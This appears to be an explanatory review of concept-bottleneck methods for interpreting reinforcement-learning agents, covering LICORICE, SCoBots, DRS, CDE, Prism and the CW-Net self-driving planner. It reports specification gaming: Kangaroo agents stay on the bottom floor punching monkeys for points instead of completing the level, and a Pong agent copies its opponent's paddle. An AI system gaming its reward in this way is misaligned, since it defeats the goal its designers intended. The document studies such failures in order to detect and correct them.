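| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

LICORICE matched the joint model with 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. But each labelled state needs a value for every concept, so the 5,000 Pong states amount to 35,000 values. The labels came from the games' source code or memory, which stood in for a perfectly accurate expert.

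To test whether old labels were the problem, Ye and colleagues ran LICORICE with a single round. Outdated labels did serious damage in only one of the four environments tested, PixelCartPole, where the reward fell from 100% to 53%. In DoorKey, DynamicObstacles and Boxing, the reward changed by at most two percentage points, although the concept error in Boxing rose from 5% to 14%.

A high reward also doesn't show that the concepts are right. In Pong, one of the rival methods earned 98% of the maximum reward while getting 54% of its concept values wrong. The error rate may be high partly because some concepts have hundreds of possible values and a near miss counts as an error. As in sequential training, the task predictor can also adapt to g's consistent mistakes. Either way, someone reading the concept values to understand the agent's play would often see a wrong number.

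### A vision-language model as the expert

Ye and colleagues also replaced the perfect expert with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images. With GPT-4o's labels, LICORICE reached 83% of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but only 22% in Boxing, 13% in Pong and 6% in PixelCartPole.

Even on DoorKey's four-by-four grid, GPT-4o was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open. In PixelCartPole, its mean squared error for the pole's angle was 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 radians, and the angle never exceeds 0.21 radians in either direction. Always answering "upright" might have been as accurate. GPT-4o was also poor at estimating speeds, which it had to work out from several frames.

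More labels from GPT-4o did not always help. In some environments, the reward and the concept error went up and down as the labeling budget grew, probably because the extra labels added more mistakes. GPT-4o is now an old model. A current one would probably label these simple scenes much better, and LICORICE could use it without any changes.

### Correcting an agent during play

To test intervention in grid and Atari games, Ye and colleagues randomly changed each concept value with a probability of 20%, which greatly reduced the reward. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most helpful, and the reward recovered. In two DoorKey examples, correcting only the "door open" concept changed the agent's next action.

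This shows that the policy depends on its concepts. It is less clear whether a person could correct those concepts during play. A radiologist corrects a concept once per x-ray, but an agent that balances a pole for 500 steps predicts its concepts 500 times. If g keeps misjudging the pole's speed, someone has to keep correcting it faster than a person can type.

LICORICE's task predictor is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, so a person can see which concept values go in and which action comes out, but not the rule that connects them.

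### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

A readable rule exposed a flaw in an agent that appeared to play Pong well. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), whose final step is a decision tree.

A SCoBot computes its concepts in two stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations from these properties, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts, and a program then converts the network into a tree of threshold questions. In the game Skiing, for example, one agent steered right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than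 15 pixels.

The relations matter because each test in the tree compares one number with a threshold. A tree that has only the heights of the ball and the paddle needs a long series of tests to determine whether the ball is above the paddle. With the difference between the heights as a concept, it needs one. Removing the relations hurt the tree-based agents in six of nine Atari games, but it clearly hurt the neural network versions in only one, since a network can compute differences itself.

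Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as ordinary deep agents in all nine games. SCoBots had an advantage, because the researchers had removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards of their own. In Skiing, the ordinary agents and the SCoBots without this guidance both did worse than random play, while the guided SCoBots reached human level. The agents also read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory, so they did not have to learn a concept predictor. When the researchers simulated detection errors, the neural network versions still learned well in every game except Kangaroo.

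In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. An unguided SCoBot's tree depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's programmers had made the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore play well by copying its opponent. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

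Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. The scores of both the SCoBot and ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness in the deep agents. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, which seemed sensible.

The researchers fixed this by leaving the opponent out of the list of objects. An agent trained this way played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Editing a concept score during play would not have helped, because every score was correct. The policy used the scores wrongly, and the researchers found this mistake because they could read the tree.

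In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because that earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the baby, and an agent trained with it completed the level. The concepts made this reward easy to write, although a developer with access to the objects' positions could give the same reward to an agent without a bottleneck.

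Listing objects doesn't suit every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to find a way through a maze, and Delfosse and colleagues leave concepts for mazes to future work.

### Which concepts does a decision need?

In both systems, people chose the candidate concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates the choice from a larger list. It treats a concept as relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse states that require different actions.

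They measure this with action values. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For a set of concepts, the abstraction error ε is the largest difference

|Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

over all actions a and all pairs of states s and s′ that have the same concept values. If ε is 0, the concepts merge only states that are equally good for every action. The algorithm, called DRS, searches for the k concepts that make ε as small as possible.

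Raman and colleagues give an example with four states in a ring. States 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 at every step, and states 2 and 4 give none. The agent can stay or move to either neighbour. If it may use only one concept, "the number is even" is enough to choose the right action, because the agent should stay on odd numbers and move from even ones. With "the number is divisible by 3", the agent can't distinguish states 1, 2 and 4, so it leaves state 1 when it should stay. The average total reward is 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

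They also prove that using the concepts lowers total reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². The bound is exact when ε is 0 but very loose otherwise, so it guarantees little about a list of concepts that is good but not perfect. Their figures for the ring correspond to γ = 0.9, which makes ε equal to 1.9 for the second concept. The bound then allows a loss of 380, although no policy in this game can get a total reward above 10.

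In experiments, DRS recovered the sets of concepts that people had chosen by hand, and its policies did as well or better. It also made corrections more effective. DRS can choose only from the candidates it receives, so someone still has to supply a list that contains the right concepts.

### Concepts that drive an action and concepts that accompany it

In LICORICE and SCoBots, the policy chooses actions using only its concepts. Some newer agents learn concepts without this restriction. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms for tasks such as opening a microwave door. Image models marked which pixels belonged to the door handle, and the arm's network learned to mark the same pixels from its own camera images. The network also received an extra reward for reaching views in which it marked the handle poorly, which encouraged it to explore around the handle.

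The outlines helped training. Mao and colleagues report better results than every alternative on four of five simulated tasks, and a success rate of 80% on a real arm. But the policy acts on latent features, which can contain much more than the outline that can be reconstructed from them. So even when an accurate outline shows that the network has located the handle, the arm may have moved because of other information in those features.

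Researchers can test whether a concept drives an agent's actions by interfering with it and watching what the agent does. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to one of a set of numbered concepts. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo. When the researchers replaced its moves with random legal ones wherever concept C16 was active, which was in about 15% of positions, it won only 51.8% of games. The moves in those positions therefore mattered, but random moves in 15% of positions would hurt any Go player, so the result is weak evidence that C16 stands for a recognisable idea. *Prism* also describes a more direct test, in which the researchers assign a position to a different concept and check whether the agent's move changes.

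### Attaching concepts to a car's planner

The best-known recent application is in a self-driving car. On September 2, 2026, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the self-driving company Motional announced the publication of CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) in *Nature*. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, an earlier paper by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), describes how it works.

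CW-Net changes the car's planner, the part that decides where to drive. The planner receives a description of the scene, including the road and the other vehicles, and proposes several possible paths, called trajectories. For each trajectory i, it computes a list of latent features, zᵢ, and a final layer R turns these into a score:

rᵢ = R(zᵢ).

The car follows the trajectory with the highest score. The planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving to give high scores to trajectories that resemble a human driver's.

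Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two new ones and left the rest of the network unchanged. A concept classifier C scores concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a new layer R′ computes the trajectory's score from these alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ)).

C trains on labels for the type of driving scenario, while R′ trains to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. The training set contains 130 million scenes from self-driving cars, each with several labelled concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. A screen in the car shows the concept scores of the chosen trajectory as percentages.

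In simulation, the modified planner drove as well as the original, differing by less than 1% on every measure. However, its concept classifier made many errors. In the 2024 results, it detected 77% of the concepts that were present, but only 23% of its detections were correct. MIT News attributes accurate concept detection to the large training set, but The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published validation results also contain classification errors.

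Good driving with poor concepts suggests leakage, and the way the planner chooses a trajectory makes leakage easy. All the candidate trajectories start from the same scene, so whether a cyclist is nearby is largely the same for all of them. R′ can rank them only by the differences in their concept scores, which may be very small.

As with the "fur" scores of cats and dogs, a tiny difference in a concept's score can be enough to decide the outcome. If "approaching stopped vehicle" scores 88% for a trajectory that brakes and 87% for one that continues, R′ can weight the gap heavily enough for braking to win. The screen would show nearly the same number either way.

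Tomov writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the explanations directly determine how the car drives. They do determine which trajectory the network chooses, but the network proposes the trajectories without using the concepts, and separate safety systems can overrule its choice. The explanations may also be what Madsen and colleagues call causally faithful without being semantically faithful.

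### Three surprises on the test track

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They describe three situations where the driver had misunderstood the car.

In the first test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off. This test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts accompany the planner's decision but do not determine it, so the score was a useful clue to why the car stopped but played no part in stopping it.

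The second situation used the version in which concepts drive the choice. The car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone, and the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before it stopped, although no vehicle was there. The driver thought the cone was the cause, but when the researchers removed it, the car braked at the same place with almost the same pattern of speed and concept scores. This rules out the driver's theory, but it doesn't show that the concept's label correctly describes what the planner detected. Overwriting the concept score to see whether the planner kept going would test the explanation more directly.

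In the third, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this over several runs and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit them. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

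The cyclist case is the most convincing of the three, because the explanation revealed a dangerous fault that was not visible in the car's behaviour. But with a classifier this unreliable, a low score could also have come from a detection error, and the driver could not have told from the screen which it was.

### Did people predict the car better?

Kenny and colleagues followed the track tests with an online study of 120 people, who saw simulated versions of the three situations. One group received CW-Net's explanations and the other received generic ones. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the generic group, a large and statistically significant difference.

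This study measured whether people gave up a wrong belief after reading an explanation that contradicted it, not whether they could predict what the car would do. People might have done the same after reading a false explanation, but the study had no group that received one. The studies of doctors and sparrow-watchers were stricter because they counted correct answers.

The research later published in *Nature* did test prediction. According to MIT News, CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the car's behaviour in larger online studies that used real driving situations from Las Vegas. Neither the article nor Tomov's account gives a figure for the improvement. "Significantly" may mean only that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, so we can't tell whether the gain was large enough to matter on the road.

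The planner was experimental and had known gaps, so the explanations had more faults to reveal than they might have had with a finished product. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers' project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited range of scenarios with one type of planner. According to the page, drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. The driver on the track could repeat a run until the pattern became clear, but a driver in traffic may have only a second or two to decide whether to brake.
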